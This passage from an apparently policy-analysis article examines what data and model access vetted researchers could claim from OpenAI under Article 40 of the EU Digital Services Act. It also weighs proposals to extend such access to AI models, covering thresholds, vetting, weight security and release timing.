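The table sorts the material that researchers might want from OpenAI by how strong their claim to it would be.

| Strength of the claim | Material |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Searches, the sources ChatGPT retrieved and cited, users' clicks, tests of changes to search, and records of how ChatGPT places advertisements |
| Contestable | Conversations without a search, internal policies on news sources, the model's standing instructions, and the data OpenAI used to train it to write search answers |
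| Unclear or weak | Weights and internal computations, unreleased models, and models that OpenAI sells only to businesses |

Advertising may become an important subject. Olaizola Rosenblat reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 markets a week before the designation, and that it matches them to the topic of the conversation. Advertisers supply "context hints" that describe the conversations in which they want their advertisements to appear. She thinks OpenAI might resist putting these hints in the public advertisement archive that the Act requires. It could argue that the duty to disclose targeting covers only advertisements aimed at groups of people, not those aimed at topics. A vetted researcher could still request the hints, for instance to find out whether a company can advertise beside conversations about symptoms of illness.

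Researchers' claim to training data is open to dispute because the recital that mentions it is about what regulators may demand. Their claim to internal policies is uncertain in the same way as a claim to a platform's strategy memos.

The delegated act's examples of data include nothing like model weights, although one could argue that weights are data because they are numbers in a file. Researchers would also have to show that they needed the weights, which would be difficult for a study of which newspapers ChatGPT cites.

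An unreleased model has no users in the EU, so it does not yet pose a risk through the designated service. But companies must assess the risks of an important new feature before they introduce it, as AlgorithmWatch pointed out about AI Overviews. A researcher might be able to request the records of that assessment after the release.

The largest gap is the models that OpenAI sells to businesses, because when a bank builds an assistant on one of them, the bank's customers are not using ChatGPT. Mast suggests that the two laws could complement each other, with the AI Act covering risks in the model and the Digital Services Act covering the service people use. This division is sensible for officials, but researchers have a right of access only under the Digital Services Act.

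### What would change if the right covered models

A law that extended researchers' right of access to cover AI models would need a different solution for each part of Article 40. Replacing the word "platform" with "model" would not be enough.

| Part of Article 40 | Platform or search engine | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 45 million monthly users in the EU | The AI Act uses the amount of computation in training |
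| Systemic risk | Harm from the design or use of a service | Harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models |
| Object of access | Records of what happened | A system on which researchers can run experiments |
| Security | A leak exposes the people in the records | A leak of weights gives others a working copy |
| Vetting body | A national coordinator | None yet, though the AI Office has relevant expertise |
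| Timing | After people have started using the service | Before release for some risks, after release for others |

The number of users is a reasonable measure of a platform's influence, but a model can reach people through many separate products. Ten services with 10 million users each could run on one model and reach up to 100 million people without any of them meeting the Digital Services Act's user threshold. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category if the developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. That threshold can identify a powerful model before anyone uses it, but it could miss a smaller model behind a popular companion app, where a study of delusions might be most useful. A right of access could apply to models that meet either threshold, with users counted across all the products built on a model.

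The law's definition of risk would determine which studies qualify. Under the Digital Services Act's definition, researchers could study everyday harms such as bad election advice, but they would struggle to justify testing a model that has no users yet. The AI Act's definition suits tests for dangerous abilities but might exclude a study of delusions. Legislators could avoid both problems by accepting projects that meet either definition.

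A right of access to models would add most to what researchers receive. Researchers could use conversation logs to establish that users who received a certain kind of reply later became more deluded, but those users might have been more ill to begin with. With access to the model, a researcher could rerun the same conversation hundreds of times and change only one detail, such as whether ChatGPT remembers earlier chats. The Belgian team could put its election questions to the model with the retrieved pages in reverse order, and find out whether position or content determines which newspapers ChatGPT cites.

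Researchers can run a weak version of these experiments with an ordinary account. A legal right of access could add a fixed version of the model, control over its memory and standing instructions, and the ability to switch off filters that hide its behaviour. For some projects, it could also cover the model's internal computations. Researchers would still need the logs to count the people affected.

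Experiments also cost the company more than copying existing records, because every reply requires computing power. Article 40 does not have to limit how many experiments a researcher may run, but a law on models would need to, and someone would have to pay for the computing power.

Structured access and secure enclaves could protect a model's weights, but they can't stop a researcher from remembering a dangerous answer obtained from a version without safeguards. A law would therefore need stricter vetting for access to such versions than for tests of how a model chooses its news sources.

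**Vetting.** Coordinators have to judge whether a university can protect personal data, and even that has been slow. Few are likely to know how to protect a model's weights. The AI Office has rules for giving appointed experts access to models, so it could manage the technical side. Having it approve projects would be awkward, because some researchers may want to investigate whether it is doing its job. A coordinator could approve the research question and the AI Office could set the security conditions, though involving two authorities might make vetting even slower.

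Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 about four months after Sonnet 4. Under a procedure as slow as Article 40's, a researcher who applied for access to Sonnet 4 on the day of its release would have waited about 20 weeks, even if Anthropic had raised no objection, and Sonnet 4.5 would already have been on sale. A workable right of access would therefore have to let an approved project continue on later versions, or require developers to keep old versions available. Testing before release would need a group of researchers whom the authorities had approved in advance, because no developer could reasonably delay a product while a coordinator considered each application.

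### Proposals to extend the law

Pierri and colleagues made their proposal before the designation. They argue that large language models such as ChatGPT meet all the criteria of the Digital Services Act, because they are intermediary services with millions of users in the EU and could, for example, influence elections. They call the failure to cover these models a "regulatory blind spot".

The Commission has now removed part of that blind spot without a new law, and Mast expects it to designate other chatbots with similar search functions once they have enough users. Article 40 would then apply to them too. But Pierri and colleagues do not clearly distinguish a model from a service. ChatGPT can be an intermediary when it finds and passes on other people's web pages. The model inside it is harder to call an intermediary, especially when a hospital or bank uses the model in its own software.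 Legislators would have to change the Act's basic definitions to cover such a model.

Cost is another objection to more designations. Verfassungsblog's article, which supports designating chatbots, cites estimates that compliance costs a single large platform from $150 million to €260 million a year. It warns that such costs could protect established companies from new competitors. However, the estimates cover all of the Act's duties, and researcher access would account for only part of the cost. Newcomers are also exempt until they reach the user threshold.

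Hartmann and colleagues would instead amend the AI Act to give outside researchers and civil society groups access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. People without formal approval would get at least black-box access, and vetted researchers would get more. They would also legalise responsible scraping for audits, protect good-faith auditors from retaliation, and require companies to publish audit results unless these contain sensitive information or trade secrets. Companies or governments could provide funding, and a board representing different interests could choose which researchers receive it.

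They acknowledge that compulsory black-box access through an API could let people use a commercial product without paying for it. A cap on free queries would reduce the loss but also limit the research, since even a study of simple bias may need many queries. The amendment focuses on high-risk systems, many of whose developers may be small companies that could not easily supervise outside researchers, and the records can include job applications or medical histories. It would also leave out most uses of ChatGPT unless legislators extended it to general-purpose models.

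Hartmann and colleagues hoped that the delegated act under the Digital Services Act would admit non-profits and investigative journalists as vetted researchers. But the Act itself requires vetted researchers to be affiliated with a research organisation, so the Commission could not have removed that requirement in a delegated act.

Both proposals come from academics, and neither is a bill. Normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation, which the Parliament and the Council then negotiate. They could have added a right of access for researchers when they amended the AI Act in July 2026, but did not.

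In a first evaluation of the Digital Services Act in November 2025, the European Commission (2025) described the law as still at a "relatively early but important stage". Article 91 requires a broader evaluation by 17 November 2027, when OpenAI will have been subject to Article 40 for less than eleven months.
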